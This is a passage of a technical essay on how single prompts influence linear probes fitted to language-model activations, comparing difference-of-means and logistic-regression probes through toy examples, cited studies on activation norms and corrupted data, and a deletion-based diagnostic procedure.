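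| r | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3° | 41° |
| 50 | 19° | 45° |
| 200 | 90° | 45° |

At r = 10, logistic regression has already lost most of its weight on the first feature, since the second classifies all 100 prompts correctly by itself. In the dataset with one feature, it kept more than half that weight at the same r because no other feature could replace the first. Here the change in direction does little harm to detection as long as the two features agree in new prompts, but it could do real harm if they disagree or if someone uses the direction for steering.

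Logistic regression can't turn much beyond 45 degrees in this example, because by then it hardly uses the first feature. The difference of means has no such limit, and its first entry reaches zero at r = 99 and then becomes negative. For very large r, the probe points almost entirely towards the misplaced prompt.

In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2018) fitted logistic regression to a single informative feature and added 5 and then 10 outliers to one class, which flattened the fitted curve. They then added 999 features unrelated to the labels, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. As the number of outliers grew, the informative feature's weight became harder to distinguish from those of the irrelevant features. Outliers that make a weight only slightly too small when there is one feature can therefore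 make it hard to tell from noise when there are a thousand.

The examples so far all follow from how logistic regression handles an extremely long activation. Setting θ to zero gives a total loss of 100 log 2, or about 69, so the fitted probe's loss can't be higher than that. If the probe put a prompt of norm r on the wrong side, with a score of −rc, that prompt alone would add at least rc to the loss. Therefore c can be at most about 69/r, which goes to zero as r grows. By contrast, a very long prompt on the right side adds almost nothing to the loss or its gradient.

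In the limit of large norm, a positive prompt requires only that the logistic-regression probe not point away from it. A probe perpendicular to the prompt already meets this requirement, so the prompts at (1, r) and (−1, r) hardly turn it when r is large. A probe that does point away loses its component along the prompt's direction, as happens with (−r, 0). The difference-of-means probe instead turns towards the prompt until the two point in the same direction.

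### Good and bad leverage points

In ordinary regression, statisticians call an observation a leverage point if its predictors lie far from the rest. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) calls it a good leverage point if it follows the pattern of the majority and a bad one if it doesn't. An observation with ordinary predictors but an unexpected outcome is a vertical outlier. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that good leverage points make the fit more accurate.

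*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) extends the distinction between good and bad leverage points to logistic regression. Both kinds lie far from the rest of the data, but the model misclassifies only the bad ones. By this definition, (1, 100) is a good leverage point and (−50, 0) is a bad one.

Under the definition, whether the prompt at (−1, 100) looks bad or good depends on whether the probe was fitted to it. A probe fitted to the other 99 prompts misclassifies it, while a probe fitted to all 100 classifies it correctly and with confidence. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* describes the same problem in least squares, where bad leverage points pull the fit toward themselves and often go unnoticed. The problem is probably more common for language-model probes, because a probe with more dimensions than prompts can fit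 nearly any prompt.

The distinction between good and bad leverage points matters little for the difference of means. A good leverage point at (1, 100) turns it by 45 degrees, and a bad one at (−1, 100) turns it by 46 degrees. Even a correctly labelled prompt that is easy to classify can dominate a mean.

*A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (Basu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) summarises an earlier result that vertical outliers and good leverage points have bounded influence on the logistic fit, while the influence of a bad leverage point tends to infinity as its norm grows. This result covers only first-order influence, and bounded influence can still be large. For example, the prompt at (−1, 1) is close to a vertical outlier, yet it turns the lightly penalised probe by 63 degrees.

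### Shrinking to zero

Although bad leverage points have infinite influence, Croux and colleagues proved that they can't make the logistic coefficients arbitrarily large. Wherever the outliers are placed, the coefficients stay below a limit that depends only on the original data and the number of outliers added. In linear regression, a single added outlier can make the coefficients arbitrarily large.

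The proof requires the original classes to overlap, so that every coefficient vector of length 1 misclassifies at least one original point by a margin of at least m > 0. Coefficients of length L then have a total loss of at least mL, because the logistic loss of a misclassified point is at least as large as its score on the wrong side. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of N log 2, where N is the number of points including the outliers. The fitted coefficients can't have a higher loss than this, so L is at most N log 2/m.

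The toy dataset doesn't satisfy this condition because its classes don't overlap, but the penalty still limits the length of θ. At the fitted θ, the penalty term can't exceed the total loss at θ = 0, which is n log 2, so (λ/2)‖θ‖² is at most n log 2. For 100 prompts and λ = 1, θ can't be longer than 11.8, wherever the moved prompt goes.

The condition matters in another way if outliers replace good observations instead of being added to them. If they replace the last few points that make the classes overlap, the data become separable, and without a penalty the coefficients grow without limit. Croux and colleagues attribute this observation to Christmann's earlier work.

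Croux and colleagues showed that two outliers per predictor are always enough to shrink the coefficients of a logistic regression to zero. They put two points with opposite labels at the same place, very far out along each axis. If the boundary passes far from even one pair, the model badly misclassifies one of that pair's points. If it passes close to all the pairs, it leaves some of the original points far on the wrong side. Either way, the loss is higher than with coefficients near zero.

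Under the theorem, two outliers per dimension are certain to be enough, but far fewer can do a lot of damage, as the single prompt at (−50, 0) does in one dimension. For a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, two per dimension is 8,192 outliers, more than most training sets contain, so the theorem by itself gives little practical reason to worry about such a probe.

The theorem also concerns the length of the coefficient vector. Croux and colleagues remark that its direction can never break down in their sense, because directions form a sphere, which has no boundary. Direction matters most for a probe, so the collapse is harmful mainly when it shrinks some coordinates more than others.

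They tested the effect on Pregibon's small dataset about blood vessels by adding one case with the outcome "constriction" at the point (s, s) and varying s. Without the added case, the fitted slopes were 5.22 and 4.63. For large positive s, where the model predicts constriction, adding the case did not change the slopes. As s became very negative, both slopes approached zero and the share of correctly classified cases fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

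Joossens (2006), in *Robust Discriminant Analysis*, ran the mirror image of this experiment, adding a case without constriction and moving it towards large positive s. At s = 4 the added case was already a huge outlier but hadn't affected the error rate. The error rate climbed only when the case was moved further out, eventually reaching about 50 per cent. Joossens attributes the delay to the outlier's position close to the line that runs through the centre of the data perpendicular to the boundary, where an outlier affects the error rate least. The prompt at (−r, 0) is in the same position, and it shrinks the probe long before it changes the probe's rankings.

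Joossens also compared logistic regression with Fisher's discriminant, the covariance-corrected probe. Each training set had 200 observations with three predictors, and contaminated sets had 10 extra points far out on the wrong side. The table gives the average error rate (%) on new data over 1,000 training sets.

| Data | Logistic, clean | Fisher, clean | Logistic, with outliers | Fisher, with outliers |
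|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, means 1 standard deviation apart | 31.5 | 31.5 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Normal, means 3 standard deviations apart | 7.0 | 6.9 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Log-normal | 17.3 | 25.5 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

Extreme points on the wrong side ruined both methods about equally. But logistic regression did much better than Fisher's discriminant on the clean log-normal data, where the distribution's long tail produced many extreme values, all correctly labelled. This supports both Pregibon's warning, which fits the mislabelled extreme points, and the more favourable view on the George Mason page, which fits the correctly labelled ones.

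The simulation is limited evidence about probes. Error rates depend on the threshold as well as the direction, so some of the gap on log-normal data may come from a badly placed threshold. The ten outliers also lay close together, and in three dimensions a probe has few directions that avoid them. Finally, Fisher's discriminant differs from the plain difference of means, and a single distant outlier affects the two very differently.

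### What would change the answer

In thousands of dimensions, a long deviation is usually mostly perpendicular to the probe. Most high-norm prompts should therefore resemble (1, r) or (−1, r), and the difference of means is more sensitive to them once their norm is several times the ordinary norm. Logistic regression is more sensitive to a prompt on the wrong side if the prompt has an ordinary norm or if much of its length lies along the probe. This answer depends on several assumptions that could fail.

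A very strong penalty removes the advantage of logistic regression. For the prompt at (1, 100), the logistic probe turns by 0.75 degrees when λ = 1, by 18 degrees when λ = 1,000 and by 39 degrees when λ = 10,000, approaching the 45 degrees of the difference of means. The penalty has to be strong compared with the curvature that the long prompt adds to the loss, which can be as much as r²/4, or 2,500 here. A λ that makes the two probes almost identical on ordinary data may therefore still leave them pointing in very different directions when one activation is very long.

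Standardising the activations before fitting limits the influence of a long activation, because that activation also inflates the standard deviation by which its coordinates are divided. In a dataset of n prompts, no standardised coordinate can exceed √(n − 1). In the toy dataset, the moved prompt at (1, r) has a standardised vertical coordinate of 9.95 whatever r is. In standardised coordinates, the difference of means therefore turns by 5.7 degrees for every r, and logistic regression with λ = 10, the value that Bajwa and Poesio use, turns by 2.8 degrees.

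Converted back to the original coordinates, the same logistic probe turns by 26 degrees for r = 1, 2.9 degrees for r = 10 and 0.3 degrees for r = 100. A prompt of nearly ordinary norm on the *right* side now has a strong effect on it, because only that prompt varies along the vertical axis, and standardising stretches a small variation there to the same size as the difference between the classes. The cap also applies to each coordinate separately, so a prompt that is extreme in thousands of coordinates can still have a much larger norm than the others after standardising.

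Sensitivity also depends on the source of the extra norm. If both prompts in a contrastive pair share a large component, it cancels in the difference of means. It may not cancel exactly in logistic regression, because the two prompts can have different residuals. The difference of means could easily be the less sensitive probe for such pairs.

The angle by which a probe turns can exaggerate the practical difference between the two methods. If all new prompts lie at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), even a difference-of-means probe that has turned by 45 degrees ranks them perfectly, because their vertical coordinates don't vary. If those coordinates instead vary with a standard deviation of 1, that probe misclassifies about 16 per cent of the prompts with a threshold of zero, while a logistic probe that has turned by 0.75 degrees makes practically no errors.

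## What do measurements on language models show?

In the toy datasets, the difference of means was more sensitive than logistic regression to a single prompt once that prompt's norm reached several times the ordinary norm. Llama and Qwen models rarely produce such large norms at the last token of a prompt, which is where many probes are trained. Large norms are more likely in Gemma models, and in averages over tokens that include the first one.

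### How uneven are the norms?

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured activation norms three-quarters of the way up seven models, using ten collections of text that included web pages, news stories, biomedical questions and code. For each model and collection, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norm divided by its average. The table gives the mean coefficient over the ten collections.

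| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The low coefficients of variation for the last token mean that few prompts can have very long activations. If a share f of the prompts had five times the average norm, the coefficient of variation would be at least 4√(f/(1 − f)). At most 1 prompt in 2,500 can therefore have such a norm when the coefficient is 8 per cent, compared with up to 1 in 60 for Gemma, where it is 53 per cent.

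A prompt whose norm is three standard deviations above the average has 1.24 times the average norm if the coefficient of variation is 8 per cent, and 2.6 times if it is 53 per cent. In the earlier example, the mean of the Mistral-7B activations was 0.95 times as long as a typical activation. If activations are that similar to one another here, the prompt would have about 1.4 times the typical influence on a difference of means in the first case, and about 5.5 times in the second.

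Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the cause is Gemma's architecture, which normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream. The coefficient also depends on the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is between 5 and 6 per cent for the three sets of questions and about 13 per cent for news stories and web pages. Questions may vary less because most end in the same token. A training set that mixes several sources could vary more than the table suggests.

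### The first token

The figures for all prompt tokens are far higher, largely because of the first token. In Llama and Qwen models, this token acts as an attention sink, a position that receives surplus attention from later tokens, and its norm is very different from those of the other tokens.

If prompts are 100 tokens long and the activations of all tokens except the first have the same norm, the first token's norm would have to be about 17 times that of the others in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 94 times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to produce the figures in the table.

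A first token with such a large norm does not harm a probe that reads only the last token, but it can dominate an average over all tokens. The average divides the first token's activation by the number of tokens. If that activation has 94 times the ordinary norm, it adds 0.94 ordinary norms to the average of a 100-token prompt and 4.7 to that of a 20-token prompt. Shorter prompts therefore have averages with higher norms.

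The first token's activation doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. If every prompt opens with the same token, that token shifts every prompt's activation in the same direction, and only the size of the shift varies. A 20-token prompt among 100-token ones deviates from its class mean by about 3.8 ordinary norms, regardless of its content. If one class has shorter prompts than the other, δ also includes part of the first token's activation.

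Bajwa and Poesio avoid the problem by averaging only over tokens in which the behaviour could appear. In their example deception prompt, these are 7 of the 56 tokens. They also leave out the fixed tokens of the chat template, which made up 53 per cent of a typical training prompt for high-stakes conversations.

Single entries of an activation can also be very large. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found entries of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest entries in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40. Because models differ so much in scale, these maxima alone don't show whether any activation is unusual for its model.

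Their variance measurements are more informative. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, very few principal components account for 95 per cent of the variance. An entry that equalled 8,000 in every activation would contribute no variance, so the large entries probably appear for only some words. Li and Subramani took activations from words in full sentences, presumably including some first words, so the first-token effect may explain part of what they found.

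The main counter-evidence comes from Braun's 36 plots of pair differences, each of which has a single peak. After he divided each difference by the average length in its dataset, the spread was also similar across all 36, whether or not the behaviour was easy to steer. However, his pairs are unusually well matched. They differ only in a final answer such as "A" or "B", so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what could make either one long. His results also come from a single Llama model.

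Therefore, when similar prompts are probed at the last token of a Llama or Qwen model, probably none of them has undue influence on the probe because of its activation norm alone. The risk seems real for Gemma models, and for activations averaged over tokens that include the first one when prompts differ in length.

### Does norm carry any information about the class?

For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva also trained three linear classifiers, one on the raw activations, one on the activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. One dataset covers the truthfulness of answers, one the toxicity of comments, and two the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the average accuracy over the four datasets. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

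| Model | Raw | Length 1 | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2 | 81.3 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7 | 86.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3 | 88.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3 | 77.6 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4 | 82.2 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6 | 67.2 | 49.6 |

Rescaling never changed the accuracy on a dataset by more than 0.9 percentage points. This result is informative mainly for Gemma, because norms in the other models vary so little that rescaling hardly alters the data.

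For these properties, the extra length of a long activation carries almost no information about the class. A difference of means still includes that length in full, so the rotation it causes in the probe's direction is mostly noise. Prompts with long activations also seem to be about equally common in both classes. If there are many of them, any component they share would partly cancel in δ, but if there is only one, no other long activation offsets it.

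Aparin and Gaintseva report accuracies but not the angle between the raw and rescaled probes. Two probes can be equally accurate while pointing in quite different directions, so the results don't show that a long prompt leaves the probe's direction unchanged.

### What happens when part of the training set is bad?

Anderson and colleagues come closest to testing influence on real activations, though they changed many prompts at once. They took sets of 800 contrastive pairs and corrupted up to 40 per cent of each set with random text, swapped labels or pairs from a different behaviour. They did this for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, then steered each model with the resulting δ and measured on 200 new questions how strongly it preferred the answer that shows the behaviour.

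They repeated the experiments with Lee and Valiant's robust estimate of each class mean. This method uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the further away they are, and then averages again.

| Corruption | Direction of δ | Length of δ | Steering | With the Lee–Valiant mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | almost unchanged | shorter | little affected | matches clean data up to 30% corruption |
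| Swapped labels | changes very little | much shorter | much weaker above 20% | close to clean data except at 40% |
| Pairs from another behaviour | turns towards that behaviour | changes too | depends on how the behaviours are related | close to clean data for opposed behaviours, unreliable for similar ones |

For swapped labels, the robust mean restored much of δ's lost length but left its angle almost unchanged. Restoring the length was enough to bring steering close to its clean level because swapping had barely turned δ.

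Pairs from another behaviour did the most damage when the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions. Steering towards the intended behaviour became weaker, and in the Llama model steering also produced more of the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviours were similar, adding these pairs sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour.

The robust mean was least reliable when the mixed-in pairs came from a similar behaviour. In one case, Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset, and the robust mean gave too little weight to the genuine pairs. The resulting δ was closer to the power-seeking direction than the ordinary difference of means was. Lee and Valiant's method weights prompts by their distance from the centre, and pairs from a similar behaviour aren't far from it. The other robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried mostly gave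 almost the same result as the ordinary mean, and one that discards outliers often found none. Using ten times as much data didn't solve the problem either.

In a preliminary experiment, they placed artificial outliers directly in activation space. The outliers made up 30 per cent of the data and formed a cluster in a random direction, far enough out to turn δ by a chosen angle. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but results varied a lot between runs, and steering often still worked when δ was turned moderately.

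If such a cluster makes up 30% of the pairs and contributes nothing along the clean δ, its pair differences need to be only 2.3 times as long as δ (0.7/0.3) to turn a difference-of-means probe by 45 degrees. A single pair among 800 would need a difference 799 times as long as δ to turn the probe that far, and 141 times as long to turn it by 10 degrees. In the less consistent of Braun's datasets, the part of a typical pair difference perpendicular to δ was about five times as long as δ. Even there, one pair's difference would have to be nearly 30 times as long as usual to turn a probe fitted to 800 pairs by 10 degrees. Braun's plots show no sign of such a pair.

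Anderson and colleagues did not fit logistic-regression probes, so their results don't show which method is less affected by bad data. Swapped labels would probably rotate a logistic-regression probe more than they rotated δ, because mislabelled prompts tend to have the largest residuals.

### How steady is the difference of means?

Resampling measures stability more directly than corruption. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, drew training sets of different sizes at random from the same 36 datasets. With 5 to 30 samples, the vectors varied too much to reveal any differences between prompt styles. With 200 to 500 samples, the cosine similarity between vectors from repeated draws was above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8 degrees.

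The wording of the prompts also affects stability. In his thesis, Braun compared seven prompt styles. The standard style adds an answer such as "A" or "B" to the question and takes the activation at that answer. Two other styles leave out the answer and begin each prompt with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour; one of them also includes five worked examples. With these two styles, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets.

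The sideways part of a typical pair difference is therefore at most about as long as δ. Removing one typical pair from a set of 100 would then turn the probe by about 0.6 degrees, compared with about 3 degrees for the less consistent datasets in the standard style.

This is probably because the same pair of instructions adds nearly the same vector to every pair difference, which makes δ longer without making the deviations longer. But the extra length may represent the instruction more than the behaviour, and the vectors from these styles, though steadier, did not steer better overall.

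### Which probe does better on new kinds of data?

Several studies compare the accuracy of the two probes on data unlike their training data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 medical exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite every question and answer in four styles, from textbook prose to the shorthand of clinical notes. They then trained both probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the textbook-style versions of 400 questions and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

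Across all models and styles, the average AUROC was 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for the difference of means. These averages are nearly equal, but a pattern appears when the results are averaged by style.

| Style | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient's own words | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |

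Logistic regression is slightly ahead in three styles, and the difference of means is well ahead on clinical notes, where it leads in all four models. The figures for every style except textbook include questions whose textbook versions were used to train the probes. On unseen questions, the gap on clinical notes is 0.070. This gap grew to 0.118 when Mishra and colleagues took activations from the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question.

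They suggest that the penalty on large weights makes logistic regression rely too heavily on the textbook data, but this seems doubtful because a stronger penalty turns the logistic-regression probe towards the difference of means. If the penalty explains the gap, it is more likely too weak than too strong. Refitting with a larger λ would test this, since the gap on clinical notes should shrink.

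Bajwa and Poesio's results look different when grouped by how they turned a prompt's tokens into a score. The table gives the AUROC on data unlike the training data.

| Behaviour | Tokens used | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | last | 0.571 | 0.696 |
| High-stakes conversations | last | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| Sycophancy | last | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| Deception | average | 0.722 | 0.679 |
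| High-stakes conversations | average | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy | average | 0.825 | 0.802 |

Logistic regression does better on all three behaviours when the probes use activations averaged over tokens. When they use only the last token's activation, the difference of means does better on two behaviours and ties on the third. Only the gaps for deception with the last token and high-stakes conversations with averaging are clearly larger than the measurement uncertainty. Still, the choice of tokens may matter as much as the behaviour for which probe generalises better. A single token's activation probably reflects more of that particular word, which logistic regression can overfit, and averaging would remove some of this word-specific information.

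### Why accuracy doesn't measure influence

These comparisons are little help in judging how much a single prompt influences a probe. For example, if someone fixes a direction before seeing any data, no training prompt influences it, yet its AUROC is about 0.5 on most tasks.

AUROC also changes little when a probe turns slightly. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.72, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, and activations spread equally in every direction. Turning the probe by 10 degrees towards a dimension unrelated to the property lowers its AUROC only to about 0.717. This drop is as large as the average gap between the two methods in the medical study, although a single prompt that turned a probe by 10 degrees would be unusually influential.

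The two probes can also differ in accuracy when no single prompt has much influence. As the number of prompts grows without limit, each prompt's influence goes to zero, but logistic regression and the difference of means can still give different directions because the spread of the activations affects them differently. One probe may then detect the property much better than the other.

### The missing experiment

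None of the studies reviewed here removes prompts one at a time and measures how much the directions of both probes change on the same activations. Braun had most of what this test requires. For each of his 36 datasets, he fitted a difference of means, a linear discriminant and a logistic regression to the same 1,000 activations. He compared how well each direction separates the classes but did not measure how much it depends on any one pair.

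He found that datasets whose classes were well separated along δ also tended to have them well separated along the logistic-regression direction. Separation along δ had no statistically significant correlation with separation along the linear discriminant. In the dataset he shows as an example of poor steering, the classes did not overlap at all along the discriminant, but this is expected when there are more dimensions than prompts.

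The missing experiment needs about a thousand labelled prompts and their activations from at least one Llama or Qwen model and one Gemma model, taken both at the last token and as an average over all tokens. After fitting both probes, the experimenter removes each prompt in turn, refits, and records the angle by which each probe turns, along with the prompt's norm, its deviation from its class mean and its residual. For the difference of means, the exact formula gives the angle without refitting. A thousand logistic regressions of this size should take no more than a few hours on one machine.

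The penalty and the pairing of prompts could easily distort the result. The experiment should therefore cover several values of the penalty strength λ, chosen relative to the spread of each model's activations. If the prompts come in contrastive pairs, the experimenter should remove whole pairs as well as single prompts.

Real datasets may contain too few high-norm prompts for a clear answer. A second part of the experiment could simulate them by multiplying one prompt's activation by 2, 5 or 10, first with its correct label and then with the opposite one.

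Based on the formulas and toy examples, the norm of a prompt's activation at the last token of a Llama or Qwen model should hardly predict how far the prompt turns either probe. At that token, the prompts that turn logistic regression most should be those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In Gemma, or with averages that include the first token, the prompts with the longest activations should be among those that turn the difference of means most.

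Stretching correctly labelled activations to ten times their norm would directly test whether the toy examples carry over to real activations. If this turned the logistic-regression probe just as far as the difference-of-means probe, and the penalty was not very strong, then real activations would differ from the toy datasets in some way that affects the probes.

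## How can an over-influential prompt be found and its effect reduced?

For the difference of means, one pass through the data gives every prompt's exact effect. For logistic regression, the one-step estimate produces a shortlist of prompts, and refitting without them gives their actual effects.

### The procedure

1. Fit both probes to all the prompts in the same coordinates.
2. For the difference of means, split each prompt's deviation from its class mean into the parts along and across δ, and put them into the exact formula for the angle change φ.
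3. For logistic regression, invert S once. Then use each prompt's residual y − p and leverage h to compute its one-step change Δθ, and measure the angle between θ and θ + Δθ.
4. Rank the prompts by angle, separately for each probe.
5. Refit the logistic regression without each of the top twenty or so, one at a time, with the same λ.

The one-step estimate's division by 1 − h can determine whether the most influential prompt is identified. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) fitted a line to 1,000 points with a slope of about −1, plus one point a million units away that pulled the slope to nearly +1. First-order influence ranked an ordinary point as the most influential, because the line passes almost exactly through the distant point and leaves it with almost no residual. The exact deletion effect, which in linear regression includes the division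 by 1 − h, correctly identified the distant point.

According to statsmodels, one-step figures underestimate large changes even with the division. So it makes sense to also shortlist the prompts with the longest activations and those with the largest residuals, whatever their estimated angles.

A simple bound can rule prompts out. In a model without a constant term, removing a prompt leaves an unbalanced force of size |y − p|‖x‖, and the penalty supplies a curvature of at least λ in every direction. So θ can't move further than |y − p|‖x‖/λ, and the angle satisfies

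sin φ ≤ |y − p|‖x‖/(λ‖θ‖),

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. For an ordinary prompt in the toy dataset with λ = 1, this gives at most 0.6 degrees. With a very small λ the bound is usually too loose to help.

SAS's *Regression Diagnostics* gives no cutoffs for the usual influence measures, because their distributions are generally unknown, and recommends plotting them and looking for points that stand out. A prompt's angle, which is how far the probe turns when that prompt is deleted, can also be compared with sampling error. The jackknife, a standard method of estimating sampling error from deletion effects, implies that a fresh training set of the same size would typically turn the probe by about the square root of the sum of the squared angles. If 1,000 prompts each have an angle of 0.2 degrees, this is 6.3 degrees. Another prompt with an angle of 1 degree would add little, but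 one with an angle of 6 degrees would account for almost half of the squared total.

### What standard software reports

Statistics packages offer two related measures. DFBETAS is the one-step change in each coefficient divided by that coefficient's standard error, so a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations has 4,096 values per prompt. Cook's distance combines the changes in all the coefficients into one number, and SAS has two versions of it for logistic regression, C and CBAR. Neither DFBETAS nor Cook's distance measures an angle, which can matter a lot.

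In the statsmodels example with 39 cases, multiplying each DFBETAS value by its standard error gives the one-step change in the corresponding slope. The angle can be calculated from the changes in the two slopes.

| Case | Cook's distance | Removal turns the slope vector by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.2° |
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.6° |
| 19 | 0.07 | 2.5° |
| 29 | 0.07 | 2.5° |
| 31 | 0.06 | 2.5° |

Removing case 4 raises both slopes by 37 per cent, which makes the vector longer but barely turns it. The three cases with small Cook's distances turn it several times as far when removed. The angle between the vectors before and after removal is therefore a better measure of influence on a probe's direction, while Cook's distance is mainly useful for finding changes in the probe's confidence. The packages also usually calculate standard errors for an unpenalized fit, which doesn't exist when the data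 are separable.

### Prompts that hide one another

Deleting prompts one at a time can miss an over-influential prompt that has a near-duplicate. One example is the toy dataset with 50 positive prompts at (1, 0) and 50 negative ones at (−1, 0), after two of the positive prompts are moved to (−1, 10).

| Removed | Difference of means turns by | Logistic regression, λ = 1 | Logistic regression, λ near 0 |
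|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5.8° | 1.0° | 0° |
| Both copies | 11.8° | 11.4° | 11.3° |

Removing one copy raises the other's residual from 0.033 to 0.061, so the remaining copy's contribution to the fit nearly doubles and replaces most of what was lost. With λ near zero, it replaces all of it, and each copy appears harmless when removed alone. When λ = 1, each copy has a leverage of 0.43. For that leverage, a formula that Hu and colleagues proved for linear regression predicts that removing both copies has 8.5 times the effect of removing one. In the refits, it has 11 times the effect. Copies don't hide each other's influence on a class mean in this way, because a prompt's weight in the mean doesn't depend on the other prompts' activations.

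Huang and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for linear regression. As two nearly identical points move further out, the effects of deleting each one alone sum to zero in the limit, while the effect of deleting both generally does not vanish. They also simulated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1 and a cluster of ten distant points. The regression on all of the points had a slope of 0.52. Ranking points by the effect of deleting each one alone, even when computed exactly, selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and removing those did not make the slope negative. Removing one point at a time, then refitting and ranking again, selected exactly the ten distant points.

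*Effects of Influential Points and Sample Size on the Selection and Replicability* (2022) reports a similar case in simulated data, where one observation's influence became apparent only when the analysts deleted it together with a second one.

Hu and colleagues found, in a test on a small benchmark, that refitting and re-ranking also worked better than a single ranking for logistic regression. But they note that the method can go wrong at the first step, typically because of clusters of similar points. In the last column of the table, both copies have an effect of zero, so the ranking gives no reason to start with either of them.

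For a probe dataset it is probably safer to look for the clusters first. Prompts built from one template or copied from one source are obvious candidates. A more general test uses the cross-leverage of prompts i and j,

hᵢⱼ = √(cᵢcⱼ) [1/Σc + (xᵢ − x̄_w)ᵀS⁻¹(xⱼ − x̄_w)],

where c = p(1 − p) as before. For exact duplicates with the same label this equals the leverage of each. If it is large for some pair, the experimenter should refit without both prompts, and without the whole cluster if there are more. Very confident prompts have tiny values of c, however, so comparing the deviations directly is a useful second check.

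### What preprocessing does to each probe

Subtracting the overall mean changes neither direction, provided the logistic regression has a constant term.

Standardising divides each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation sⱼ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* explains why the two probes respond differently. A difference of means is a displacement between activations, so its coordinates are also divided by sⱼ. Logistic-regression weights are multiplied by the activations to give a score, so multiplying each weight by its sⱼ can cancel the division and leave every score unchanged.

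For logistic regression, standardising changes only the penalty. In the original coordinates, (λ/2)Σθⱼ² becomes (λ/2)Σsⱼ²θⱼ², where sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. For the same weight, the penalty is 100 times as large on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 as on one with a standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, and with overlapping classes, standardising would not change the fitted scores.

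How standardizing affects the difference of means depends on how the direction is used. For steering, multiplying each entry by sⱼ converts the direction back to the original coordinates and recovers δ exactly. Scoring prompts with the standardized direction is equivalent to using weights δⱼ/sⱼ² in the original coordinates, which is a different detector from δ. In both cases, a deletion test should recompute the standard deviations after each removal.

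Dividing each activation by its own norm limits outliers more directly. Every activation then has length 1 and every class mean has length at most 1, so no activation can be more than 2 away from its class mean. Removing one prompt from a class of n prompts therefore moves the class mean by at most 2/(n − 1).

Scaling activations to unit length works very well when the extra length lies along the component that all prompts share. In the earlier example, a prompt with 5 per cent more of that component had about five times the usual influence, and scaling makes its influence ordinary. Scaling works less well for an activation that points in an unusual direction. If the average of the scaled activations has length 0.95, as in Robbani's data, a typical deviation from it is 0.31 and the largest possible one is 1.95, so one prompt can still have six times the typical influence.

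The cap limits the shift, but how far the probe turns also depends on the distance between the class means. If the means are only 0.1 apart, one prompt in a class of 100 could still turn the probe by almost 12 degrees.

The order of centring and scaling also matters. If centring comes first, scaling stretches a prompt close to the overall mean to the same length as all the others, which can amplify noise.

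Unit scaling discards any information in the norm, though this made a negligible difference to accuracy in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests. Logistic regression also needs a new λ. If activations shrink from a norm of 100 to 1, the old λ acts as a penalty 10,000 times as strong.

### A less sensitive average

The geometric median of a class is the point m that minimises the sum of distances Σ‖xᵢ − m‖, where the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. Setting the derivative to zero gives

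Σ (xᵢ − m)/‖xᵢ − m‖ = 0.

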